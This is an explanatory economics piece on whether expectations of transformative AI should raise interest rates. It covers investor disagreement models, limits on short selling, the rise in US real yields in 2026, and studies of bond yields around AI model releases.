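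By one estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the market value of federal debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. This assumes that real interest rates rise with growth, as Chow and colleagues predict. If rates did not rise, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. With an extra half a percentage point of growth, debt would reach 124% of GDP in 2055, compared with 172% in the official forecast.

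Nominal yields could therefore fall even if people expect higher real short-term rates. Lustig, Kung and Paron attribute the fall to lower expected inflation, a smaller term premium and a higher convenience yield. As Christensen and Rudebusch point out, these changes do not lower the natural rate. A funder who saw Treasury yields fall for these reasons should not conclude that people had become more willing to postpone consumption.

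The gain may not last. Lustig, Kung and Paron note that Congress used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s with tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. The official estimates are also for ordinary growth, in which wages rise with output. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, which the United States generally taxes less heavily, revenue would grow more slowly, and displaced workers would need support.

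### New goods and longer lives

The argument for higher rates assumes that an extra dollar is worth much less to people once they are rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A person who already has twenty televisions gains little from another, but might pay a great deal for a drug that does not exist yet. The economist Philip Trammell showed in 2023 that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable no matter how much people consume. If they do, people have no reason to save less before a boom, and expecting growth does not change the interest rate.

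If new goods raise the value of an extra unit of consumption by n a year, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − n.

With log utility, ρ = 1% and growth of 30%, the interest rate is 16% if n is 15%. To keep the interest rate at 2%, n would have to be 29%. Over ten years, new goods would have to make a dollar about 18 times as useful as it would otherwise be at that level of wealth.

One reply is that past growth also brought new goods, such as antibiotics and air travel, yet Chow and colleagues still find that real rates are higher when people expect faster growth. AI would differ from past growth only if it sped up invention more than the production of existing goods. That is possible, since AI may automate research before it automates construction and farming. The objection also doesn't affect the extinction argument, because people have less reason to save for new goods if they expect to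 die before they can use them.

Longer lives could encourage saving in two ways. First, people who are less likely to die have more reason to provide for later, though this effect is small. If someone's yearly risk of death falls from 1% to 0.1%, their discount rate falls by only 0.9 percentage points. Second, people need to pay for more years without wages. Someone living on savings that would last forty years has to halve their spending if they learn they will live another eighty, assuming the savings earn no interest. Christensen and Rudebusch cite work by the economist Lukasz Rachel that attributes part of the fall in real rates since 1990 to longer retirements. But an AI boom that raised people's later incomes, or made necessities very cheap, would reduce the savings they need.

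Money can also stay valuable because people compare themselves with others. If wellbeing depends only on the gap between a person's consumption and the average, a boom that raises everyone's consumption equally does not make an extra dollar less valuable, so interest rates do not rise. Chow and colleagues accept this but regard it as an extreme case.

New goods and social comparison have different implications for valuing safety research. If rates are low because of new goods, extra consumption after the boom is valuable, and a funder should discount it at the low rate. If rates are low because people compare themselves with their neighbours, discounting at the market rate overstates the benefit to society, because each person values an extra dollar highly but giving everyone an extra dollar leaves no one better off.

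### What a given rate implies for a valuation

If the owner in the example above cannot borrow, the bond price of 1.33 is the right value for a project that pays the worker one small unit later, but it is four times what the same payment is worth to the owner. If the two can lend to each other, both value the payment at 0.53.

A moderate interest rate can mislead in the same way. With log utility and ρ = 1%, a thirty-year real yield of 2.7% could mean that everyone expects growth of 1.7% a year. It could also mean that AI owners expect their consumption to grow by 10% a year while workers, who hold the bonds, fear displacement. In either case, workers value a safe unit of consumption in thirty years at 0.44 units today. The owners in the second case value it at 0.04, using a discount rate of 11%.

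This also affects the valuation of survival benefits, for which the funder needs ρ rather than the whole interest rate. Suppose an analyst expects national consumption to grow by 10% a year, sees a yield of 2.7% and uses the Ramsey rule with log utility to calculate ρ. The result is −7.3%, as if people cared far more about later wellbeing than about their wellbeing today. At that rate, preventing an extinction in thirty years would be worth about nine times as much as preventing one now, even if the two would save equally good lives. The analyst would have wrongly attributed the low yield to concern about the future, when it came from workers' fear of losing their income.

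## What happens to interest rates when investors disagree about timelines?

When investors disagree about timelines, the price of a bond is close to an average of the prices each group would set alone, weighted by wealth. If people who expect ordinary growth own most of the wealth, the yield stays near the one they would set, even if everyone else is sure that a boom is coming. Those who expect a boom can bet on it, but they can borrow only so much, and they may win their bets when money has lost most of its value.

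### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. These figures imply an unconditional chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047.

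The same experts gave a 35% chance that AI would have at least as much impact by 2040 as agriculture had, a threshold closer to the definition of transformative AI used here.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI sooner, but they answer a different question. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, their question requires one system to pass a Turing test (conversing like a human), handle robotics, and score highly on both a broad exam and a set of programming problems. In early 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put the date at August 2032, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki.

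Leaders of AI companies have warned that AI far beyond human ability is imminent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the same panel's forecasts fall far short of those warnings. The economist Basil Halperin, one of Chow's co-authors, said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that some people in San Francisco take seriously the idea of 30% growth within five years.

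Different definitions explain part of the spread in forecasts, but experts also disagree when they answer identical questions. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Bond prices can look the same whether people disagree with each other or are each uncertain.

### The price of a bond when opinions differ

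Suppose all investors have log utility and the same pure time preference ρ, and can trade claims on every future state. Group i owns a share w_i of all wealth, including the value of future earnings, and assigns probability π_i(s) to state s at date t. Equally patient log investors spend the same fraction of their wealth each year, so w_i is also the group's share of today's consumption.

Each group buys or sells the claim on state s until its price q_s equals what one more unit is worth to the group:

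q_s = π_i(s) × e^(−ρt) × c_i(0)/c_i(s).

Here c_i(0) is the group's consumption today, which equals w_i × C₀, where C₀ is everyone's consumption today. Multiplying both sides by c_i(s) and adding up the groups gives

q_s = e^(−ρt) × (C₀/C_s) × Σ w_i π_i(s),

where C_s is everyone's consumption in state s. A safe bond is the same thing as one claim on every state, so its price is the sum of the q_s:

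bond price = Σ w_i P_i, with P_i = e^(−ρt) × E_i[C₀/C_t].

P_i is the price that group i would set if it owned everything. The market price is therefore the wealth-weighted average of these prices. Jouini, Marin and Napp (2010), in *Discounting and divergence of opinion*, prove this as a special case of a more general result. In the 2023 blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish relied on a looser version, describing asset prices as a crude wealth-weighted average across investors.

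### When a tenth of the wealth expects a boom

Take a 20-year bond with ρ = 1%. Investors with 90% of the wealth expect consumption to grow by 2% a year throughout. Alone, they would set a yield of 3.0% and a price of e^(−0.6) = 0.549. The other 10% expect 2% growth for ten years and 30% for the next ten. Alone, they would set a yield of 17% and a price of e^(−3.4) = 0.033. The market price is

0.9 × 0.549 + 0.1 × 0.033 = 0.497,

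which is a yield of about 3.5%.

The market yield is lower than the 4.4% average of the two yields because investors trade at prices, and the price the minority would pay is already close to zero. Even if the minority expected a faster boom, that price could fall by only another three cents, so the minority could never push the market yield above 3.53%.

| Share of wealth expecting the boom | 10-year yield | 20-year yield | 30-year yield |
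|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 21.7% |

Even when the two groups are equally rich, the 20-year yield is much closer to 3% than to 17%. In every row where the two groups share the market, the 30-year yield (last column) is lower than the 20-year yield, even though people who expect the boom would demand a higher yield on the longer bond. The price they would pay for a long bond is practically zero, so nearly all of the market price comes from the people who expect ordinary growth. Jouini and colleagues prove that as the maturity lengthens, the yield approaches the lowest rate that any group would set alone. They also note that disagreement can make yields rise with maturity at first and then fall, as in the 10% row.

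The yield would also be 3.5% if all investors gave the boom a 10% chance. With log utility, every price in the example would then be the same as when investors with a tenth of the wealth are certain of the boom and the rest rule it out. An analyst who assumed that investors agreed and had no doubts would conclude from the yield that they expect steady growth of 2.5%.

### What the minority owns after trading

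Jouini and colleagues point out that investors have to agree on which events are possible, because otherwise some would try to sell unlimited claims on events they think cannot happen. The example does not meet this condition, so we now assume that each group gives the other's forecast a 1% chance. The market yield is still 3.5%, but it would now be 16% if the minority were the only investors.

The minority sells most of its claims on a future without a boom and buys claims on a future with one. The minority gets 92% of all consumption if the boom comes and about 0.1% if it doesn't.

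After these trades, both groups value the bond at its market price of 0.49, as the Euler equation requires. But more than 99% of its value to the minority comes from the future without a boom, which they consider very unlikely and in which they would be almost destitute. They discount a safe payment at 3.5% because they have bet nearly everything they own on a boom.

Hardly anyone makes such bets, and the markets for them mostly do not exist. Someone who shares the minority's forecast but has not traded on it values the safe payment at 0.04 and discounts it at 16%. For that person, the market yield is the wrong rate even for a safe benefit.

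### Beyond log utility

With log utility, investors who expect to win their bets do not change how much they spend today. They feel richer, which makes them want to spend more, but they also expect a good return on their bets, which makes them want to save more, and the two effects cancel out. The first effect is stronger when γ is above 1, so disagreement raises interest rates, while disagreement lowers them when γ is below 1.

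If all investors share the same γ, the price of a claim on state s is

q_s = e^(−ρt) × (C₀/C_s)^γ × [Σ a_i π_i(s)^(1/γ)]^γ,

where a_i is group i's share of today's consumption. Suppose investors disagree only about which of two AI companies will win the market, and total consumption will be the same either way. Half of them give the first company an 80% chance and half give it 20%. With γ = 2, the term in square brackets, squared, is 0.45 for each outcome. The two claims together therefore cost 10% less than a bond would if everyone agreed, which adds about half a percentage point to a 20-year yield. The yield is now higher than either group would set alone, even though nobody has changed their forecast of growth.

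In the boom example with γ = 2, the majority alone would set a yield of 5%, and a minority with 10% of today's consumption raises it to 6.1%. This increase is about twice the increase under log utility, but the yield is still far below the 33% that the minority alone would set.

Risk tolerance also affects how much each investor's belief counts. Jouini and Napp (2007), in *Consensus Consumer and Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, find that in standard cases prices reflect an average belief weighted by risk tolerance, and an extra discount factor that depends on how widely beliefs differ. If two people have equal consumption but one has γ = 1 and the other has γ = 4, the first person's belief counts four times as much. If people with short timelines are unusually willing to take risks, they may move prices more than they would through their wealth alone.

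*Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) studies people who differ in patience rather than in beliefs. The group's rate of impatience is a weighted mean of its members' rates, with more weight on people who mind fluctuations in their consumption less. Under the usual assumptions about risk aversion, the group's rate falls as the horizon lengthens, because impatient people spend early and patient people own most of what is left.

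The result also covers disagreement about extinction, since an investor who expects a 4% yearly risk of extinction behaves like someone whose ρ is four percentage points higher. Suppose all investors have log utility. Those with half of today's consumption have a ρ of 1%, and the rest, who expect that extinction risk, act as if theirs were 5%. The group's discount rate starts at 3% and falls to about 1.5% after fifty years. Very long yields would therefore barely reflect the beliefs of investors who fear extinction.

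### Limits on borrowing and short selling

Now suppose that the 20-year bond is the only asset, so nobody can buy claims on the boom. For simplicity, suppose also that people consume only today and in twenty years, and that everyone is certain of their own forecast. The minority wants to borrow against its future wealth. If lenders allowed this, the yield would rise to 7.7%. Each member of the minority would spend 3.5 times their income today and owe 11.4 units in twenty years, when they would earn only 1.5 units if there were no boom.

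No lender who expects ordinary growth would agree to that. If the minority cannot borrow at all, the majority alone sets the yield, at 3.0%. If lenders accept promises to repay up to half of what a borrower would earn without a boom, the yield is about 3.5%. So the minority's influence depends on how much the majority will lend to people whose plans it thinks are mistaken.

The economist Edward Miller made a similar argument about shares in 1977. People who think an asset is overpriced can sell what they own, but if they cannot also sell short (borrow the asset and sell it), their opinion has no further effect on the price. The remaining owners are those who value it most. For long bonds, these are the people who expect the least growth, so limits on short selling keep yields low.

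Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that an asset's price can even be higher than what any investor would pay if they had to keep it. Suppose one group of investors will value a long bond at 0.50 next year whatever the AI news. Another group will value it at 0.30 after good AI news and 0.70 after bad news, and both groups think good and bad news are equally likely. Each group would value the bond at 0.50 today if it had to keep it. But next year the owner can sell to whichever group values it more, for 0.50 after good news or 0.70 after bad. If investors are indifferent to risk and nobody can sell short, the bond costs 0.60 today, ignoring one year's interest. For a 20-year bond, that lowers the yield from 3.5% to 2.6%.

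Short selling is much easier for US Treasury bonds than for most shares. As Chow and colleagues noted in the blog post, even small investors can buy funds that do it for them. The shortage of capital is a more serious limit. If yields fell by one percentage point before rising, a 20-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would gain about 22%. An investor who had sold short three times their savings would lose two thirds of those savings, and might have to close the position before their forecast came true.

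### Would the winnings be worth having?

Another objection is that a correct bet on transformative AI pays off when money is worth little, because people are either dead or very rich. Suppose a claim pays $100 the day after the transformation. Nobody would want to own it on the last day before the transformation, so nobody would buy it a day earlier to resell it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An investor who foresaw the transformation would therefore spend more now instead of betting, and one person's spending barely affects world interest rates.

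The effect of disagreement on interest rates depends on how much wealth the investors with short timelines own. Suppose investors with 10% of the wealth are certain that humanity will die out in twenty years. In the log model, they would spend 5.5% of their wealth a year, while everyone else would spend 1%. They would then account for 38% of today's consumption, and the 20-year yield would rise from 3.0% to 5.4%. If they owned only 0.1% of the wealth, the yield would rise by 0.03 percentage points. To have even that effect, they would have to borrow against their future earnings or sell everything they own over the twenty years.

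In the blog post, Chow and colleagues reply that investors can profit before transformative AI arrives by shorting long-term bonds and waiting for others to change their minds. They estimate that a rise of three percentage points in yields would cut the value of the $17 trillion of privately held Treasury debt by about 12%. Slightly more than half of that loss would fall on bonds maturing in more than ten years, which gives their figure of $1 trillion at stake. A fund holding long-term inflation-indexed bonds would lose about 60% by their rule of thumb, or roughly 45% after allowing for losses slowing as prices fall.

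In the 90/10 example, an investor can make such a bet by borrowing the 20-year bond, selling it for 0.497 and keeping the money at 3% for ten years, so that it grows to 0.671. If the boom then begins and everyone expects it to last, the bond is worth 0.045 and the investor gains 0.63. If it is clear by then that no boom is coming, the bond is worth 0.741 and the investor loses 0.07. Someone who is indifferent to risk should take the bet if they think the boom is more than 10% likely, and 10% is also the minority's share of the wealth.

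The winnings would still be useful because the boom would have only just begun. After a year of 30% growth, an investor with log utility values an extra dollar about three quarters as much as before. The objection is weak for a boom that takes years to make people rich. It is much stronger for a sudden catastrophe, which Chow and colleagues accept as an exception. In cases between these two, the bet's success depends on when other people change their minds, so an investor who is right about AI can still lose money.

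Their second suggestion avoids that problem. Investors who think the interest rate is too low can borrow and spend the money now. Suppose someone expects a 50% chance of extinction next year and an unchanged income otherwise. At an interest rate of zero, they can borrow $10 and expect to repay $5 on average. They would want to borrow at any rate below 100%. This works even if nobody else changes their mind, but it requires a willing lender. Chow and colleagues propose that people with short timelines use such loans to pay for AI safety research.

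All of this assumes that investors have thought about transformative AI. One reader of the blog post doubted that traders assign any probability to it, in which case prices cannot reflect one. Others replied that traders have a strong incentive to look for important risks they have overlooked. Another said that the trading firm Jane Street, where many people read about AI risk, does not make bets on interest rates that last for years. An investor who has never considered transformative AI has the same effect on prices as one who has rejected it, so the 90% in the example could include many people with no opinion.

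Several readers compared AI with Covid. Some people in their circle were stocking up on food in early February 2020, but share prices didn't start to fall until 20 February. One reader replied that investors were waiting for confirmed spread outside China. The first day when at least three other countries each reported ten or more new cases was 21 February. If investors treat AI the same way, bond yields may not rise much until faster growth is visible in the data, which would leave little time to profit from an early forecast.

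### Do accurate forecasters end up setting prices?

People who forecast well should win money from people who forecast badly, and the wealthier investors are, the more their beliefs affect prices. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006, that with complete markets and equally patient investors, the most accurate forecasters eventually own almost everything. Their theorems assume that total consumption stays within fixed limits. An AI boom might push consumption past those limits, but the result holds without them if everyone has log utility.

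In the log model, the reason is simple. Each group's consumption in a state is proportional to its starting wealth times the probability it gave that state, so relative wealth changes exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule:

To find the later ratio of investor A's wealth to investor B's, multiply the current ratio by the probability A gave to what happened, divided by the probability B gave to it. A's wealth therefore grows relative to B's if A thought the outcome more likely than B did, and shrinks relative to B's if A thought it less likely.

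Suppose the minority holds 10% of the wealth and thinks the boom has a 10% chance of starting each year, while everyone else thinks the chance is 2%. Each year without a boom multiplies the minority's relative wealth by 0.90/0.98 = 0.92, and the start of the boom multiplies it by 5.

If the minority is right and booms can happen repeatedly, its gains in boom years outweigh its losses in the long run, and fifty years of betting would typically raise its share of the wealth from 10% to about 88%. But transformative AI arrives only once. Even if the minority is right, there is a 35% chance that nothing happens for ten years, and by then its share has fallen to 4.5%. If the boom starts the following year, its share jumps to 19%, but that gain comes only after the event people wanted it to forecast.

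Investors can also bet on smaller events that come before transformative AI, such as demand for AI chips or the success of new models. Those who predicted these correctly have already grown richer, which gives their views more weight in prices. This improves the market's forecast of transformative AI only if investors who are good at predicting next year's sales are also good at predicting what happens over twenty years, and nobody has had a chance to test that.

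Blume and Easley also found that the result can fail when markets are incomplete, because people who save more can get richer even if their forecasts are wrong. Suppose two people with log utility and no time preference each earn 1 today and 1 later, and can save only in a bond that pays no interest. One forecasts their income correctly and saves nothing. The other wrongly expects AI to halve their income and saves 0.25. Their income stays at 1, so they later have 1.25, which is 25% more than the first person. If they could have bought insurance against losing income, they would have paid for cover they didn't need.

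Patience can also matter more than accuracy. An investor who correctly believes that extinction has a 4% chance each year will save less than someone who ignores the risk. The first investor gains nothing from being right if humanity goes extinct, and if humanity survives for twenty years, their wealth will have fallen by 55% relative to the second investor's.

Jouini and colleagues show that the most pessimistic investors can determine the yield on very long bonds, even if their forecasts are so poor that they eventually lose all their wealth. Other investors value these bonds so little that the pessimists' valuation makes up most of the price today.

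## What have bond markets shown about AI so far?

US real interest rates are at or near their highest level since the 2008 financial crisis, but AI is only one of several possible causes. Bond yields have tended to fall around the release dates of major AI models. This suggests that investors respond to AI news, but it doesn't show whether the news makes them expect less growth, fear for their incomes or worry less about extinction.

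### The rise in real rates

Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75% in March 2026. That summer it reached nearly 3%, which DoubleLine's *the parallel rise in real and nominal yields* (2026) describes as the highest level since the financial crisis. On 20 August the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at 2.973%. According to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), no auction had produced a higher yield since the Treasury resumed selling these bonds in 2010. Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026) reports that the yield was still about 2.95% on 24 September.

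The 10-year rate has risen more. It was 1.843% at an auction in November 2025 (TipsWatch, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025). A year later, the Treasury's daily series climbed from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). It stood at 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). A funder who discounts at this rate would have valued a safe payment of 1 due in ten years at 0.83 in November 2025 and would value it at 0.75 now.

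Inflation expectations do not seem to be the reason. Over the same period, the ordinary 10-year Treasury yield rose from 4.00% to 5.07%. The gap between the ordinary and inflation-protected yields, a rough measure of the inflation investors expect, was 2.16 percentage points at both dates. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) likewise finds that real rates account for most of the rise in 10-year yields since February 2026.

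The ordinary 30-year yield rose by 0.62 percentage points in the year to 23 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), while the 10-year yield rose by about 1.1 points. If everyone had come to expect a boom starting in fifteen years, the 30-year yield would have risen and the 10-year yield would not have changed.

A nearer boom fits better, provided investors disagree about it. In the log model from the previous section, suppose investors with 14% of the wealth become certain that 30% growth will begin in five years, while the rest still expect 2%. The 10-year yield rises by 1.1 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.5. But a change in expected monetary policy fits about as well. If investors expect the central bank to keep short-term real rates 2.2 points higher for five years, the 10-year yield rises by 1.1 points and the 30-year yield by 0.4.

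### Borrowing, deficits and the central bank

Real yields have risen in other major economies too. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) connects the rise with heavier bond sales by AI companies and governments. Yields rise when borrowers offer more bonds than investors want at the current yield.

The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concludes that AI pushes rates up moderately, and that weaker housing investment offsets much of the effect for now. It cites a projection that the five biggest investors in AI data centres will spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027, up from $200 billion in 2024. Total US private investment is about $5.5 trillion. It has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018, because housing investment has fallen as data centres have grown.

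One of them, Cristina Arellano, adds that technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption. In the Ramsey rule, consumption growth raises the interest rate, so a boom in building data centres should raise it less than equal growth in household consumption.

In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) blames the government's deficit rather than AI investment. Brooks compares how much each part of the economy saves and invests, and finds that companies are borrowing far less than they did in the technology boom of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is large by historical standards.

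In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Brooks uses a fall in AI share prices in early November 2026 to test whether AI spending had pushed yields up. If it had, worries about the future of data centres should have brought yields down, but Brooks reports that the yield on a ten-year loan starting ten years ahead did not fall. The test is suggestive, but it covers a single week, which also included the midterm elections and a jobs report showing 165,000 new jobs when forecasters expected 70,000. Good employment news raises yields and could have offset the effect of worries about AI. A reader of the post also objected that AI companies kept borrowing even as their shares fell.

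Monetary policy is the third candidate. TipsWatch traces most of the 2026 rise in real yields to an inflation shock. If investors expect the central bank to respond by raising short-term rates faster than inflation, real yields rise even if expectations of long-run growth haven't changed. The two-year Treasury yield, which depends mainly on expected central bank policy, was 4.86% in early December.

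### What news accounts for the earlier rise?

Real rates had already risen between 2021 and 2023. Christensen and Rudebusch test whether news about deficits, AI or monetary policy accounts for that rise. They estimate the natural rate of interest each day with four models of bond prices, all of which remove the term premium. They then add up only the changes in the three days around each piece of news.

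| Days counted | Average change in the natural rate, from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025 |
|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 points |
| Around fiscal news | +0.23 points |
| Around AI model releases | −0.28 points |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 points |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields, even though Christensen and Rudebusch chose a generous list of 52 events. AI releases and Federal Reserve meetings account for none of it. Before 2020, almost the whole decline in long-term yields occurred in the days around Federal Reserve meetings, so it is also puzzling that this pattern no longer holds.

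Across the 75 days around AI releases, the TIPS rate for a five-year loan starting five years ahead fell by about 0.63 percentage points. The estimated natural rate for the same years fell by less than half as much. On these estimates, the rest of the fall came from lower premiums on long or hard-to-sell bonds.

The study stops in September 2025, so it cannot explain the rise in yields in 2026. It also covers only model releases and leaves out other AI news. For example, yields may rise when a company announces a huge bond sale to pay for data centres. AI can therefore raise yields over the year even if they fall around every model release.

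### Do higher growth expectations raise real rates?

Chow and colleagues calculate real interest rates across countries from bond yields and surveys of expected inflation, then regress those rates on growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, medium-term real rates are higher when people expect faster growth, and also when growth later turns out to be faster. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relation. Most of them used short-term rates, which depend heavily on central bank policy, or cruder measures of expected inflation.

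Under the Ramsey rule, the slope of such a regression should equal γ. Survey errors add noise to measured growth expectations, which would make the estimated slope smaller than the true one.

The regressions are good evidence that growth expectations have some effect on long-term rates, but several things limit what we can infer from them about AI. Fast-growing countries may also have riskier governments or stricter controls on capital, either of which can raise yields. Where investors can move money freely between countries, differences in real rates partly reflect expected changes in exchange rates.

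The larger problem is extrapolating from these data to AI. No country in the data has grown by 30% a year, and the growth that did occur mostly raised ordinary people's wages. If AI raises output while displacing the people who buy bonds, the relation between growth and yields could reverse. Ordinary differences in growth also don't show how yields would respond to a risk of extinction.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

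Andrews and Farboodi look more directly for the effect of AI news. They list 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, starting with ChatGPT. They then track Treasury and TIPS yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. On average, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

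Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. News may have leaked. The research group METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Or something else may have lowered yields at those times.

The windows also overlap. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and with the longer window, every trading day of that year falls within the window of at least one release. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that estimates a separate effect for each day before and after a release, and adds these effects together on days that belong to several windows. This separates the releases correctly only if they all have the same effect on yields.

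### Could the falls be chance?

There are only thirty events, and many other things moved bond markets in those years. The permutation test therefore replaces the real dates with random ones, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and repeats the regression 5,000 times. The p-value is the share of these repetitions that produce a change at least as extreme as the real one.

This test assumes that one lab's release does not affect when the next lab releases its model. The time-shift test drops that assumption by keeping the real release dates and sliding the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs many days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi have to leave out releases after 7 July 2025.

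They also separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases ("faster") and later around 13 ("slower"). The table gives p-values corrected for the number of bonds and maturities they examined. The last column doubles the smaller p-value in each row to account for their having tried two windows.

| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side | Allowing for both windows |
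|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.078 |
| All | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.16 |
| Faster | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| Faster | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.06 |
| Slower | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1 |
| Slower | Time shift | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The evidence is moderate for all releases together and fairly strong for the faster ones. Over the shorter window, 10-year TIPS yields also tended to fall most when forecasters brought their date forward most, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between the change in the forecast date and the change in the yield. Over the longer window the correlation is only 0.22, which chance could easily produce.

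The result does not depend on a small group of releases. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, but the pattern remains without that date. Yields still fall around the faster releases when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any two or three dates, though some of these omissions make the fall statistically insignificant. The result for long maturities also holds when they control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they draw the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences or Treasury auctions.

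Share prices are a reason for caution. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the labs, moved unusually around the releases, apart from brief periods early in the windows. It would be odd for a release to change investors' view of the whole economy without changing their view of Nvidia. But Nvidia's share price is so volatile that a moderate response would be hard to detect.

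### What the falls would mean in a simple model

To turn the falls into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi assume complete markets and a single typical investor. They use forward rates, which are the yearly rates that investors can fix today for loans that start later. For a loan that starts in ten years and lasts n years, the part of the forward rate that depends on AI is approximately

δ + γμ − ½γ²nσ².

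Here δ is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or extreme abundance), μ is expected growth and σ² is uncertainty about growth. A change in δ or μ shifts the forward rate equally for every n. A change in σ² affects longer loans more, because an error about the growth rate accumulates over time.

Compared with ordinary dates, forward rates fell by 0.098 points around the average release, and by nearly the same amount for every n. Only about 1% of random sets of dates gave a larger fall. Uncertainty therefore seems to have played little part, and the model leaves two possibilities:

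- If the chance of an extreme outcome did not change, γ times the change in growth equals −0.098. With γ = 2, investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points per release.
- If expected growth did not change, investors lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points per release.

Any mixture of the two would fit equally well. At maturities of nine years or more, ordinary Treasury bonds also rose in price relative to TIPS. In the model, a change in the chance of extreme outcomes cannot explain this on its own.

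The figures become hard to believe when multiplied by 30 releases. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. In that case, investors in November 2022 would have seen at least a 45% chance of extinction or abundance within twenty years. The multiplication probably exaggerates the changes, because the windows being averaged overlap and the same fall in yields can be counted several times. But even a third of these changes would be a large revision for investors to make in three years.

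### How the interpretation changed

The 2025 version of the paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024. In it, Andrews and Farboodi used the simple model to interpret the falls in yields as lower expected growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. The July 2026 version covers about twice as many releases, adds the comparison with Metaculus, and presents the simple model as only one possible interpretation. Andrews and Farboodi now say that their data cannot distinguish between the simple model and the models in which good AI news lowers yields by hurting the people who buy bonds, enriching people who save a lot, or making government debt safer.

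They have some evidence on the last explanation, that AI news made US government debt safer. If it did, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the faster releases, but it mostly did not. This counts against the simplest form of the explanation, although the insurance contracts they examined cover only five years and default is not the only risk of holding Treasury bonds.

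None of the explanations accounts for the difference between faster and slower releases. If good AI news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but it did not. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 points around the slower ones. Nearly all of that movement happened in 2022 and 2023. After that, the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise, so the suggestion is reasonable for the early releases but has little support for the later ones.

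### Open and closed models

All the labs in the main sample keep their flagship models closed, so people can use them only through the companies' services. Over the same period, Meta and DeepSeek released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Andrews and Farboodi report that Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), found that yields fall around closed releases but rise around open ones. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, the falls around faster releases become less significant, as one would expect if yields rise around open releases.

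The contrast makes it less likely that some general feature of release dates explains the falls, since that feature would need to have opposite effects for the two kinds of model. It is less clear what the contrast implies about investors' beliefs. Open models might spread AI's gains more widely, so that the people who buy bonds expect to be richer and save less. But safeguards are easier to remove from a model that anyone can download, so investors might see a greater chance of catastrophe. Either belief would raise yields, but a safety funder would draw opposite conclusions from the two.

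### Beliefs inferred from capital spending

Companies' spending gives a more optimistic picture than bond yields around model releases do. Wachter and Wachter use large technology firms' investment in AI and industry forecasts to estimate the growth that would justify such spending. They arrive at the 7% a year mentioned earlier, which raises the safe rate only slightly in their model.

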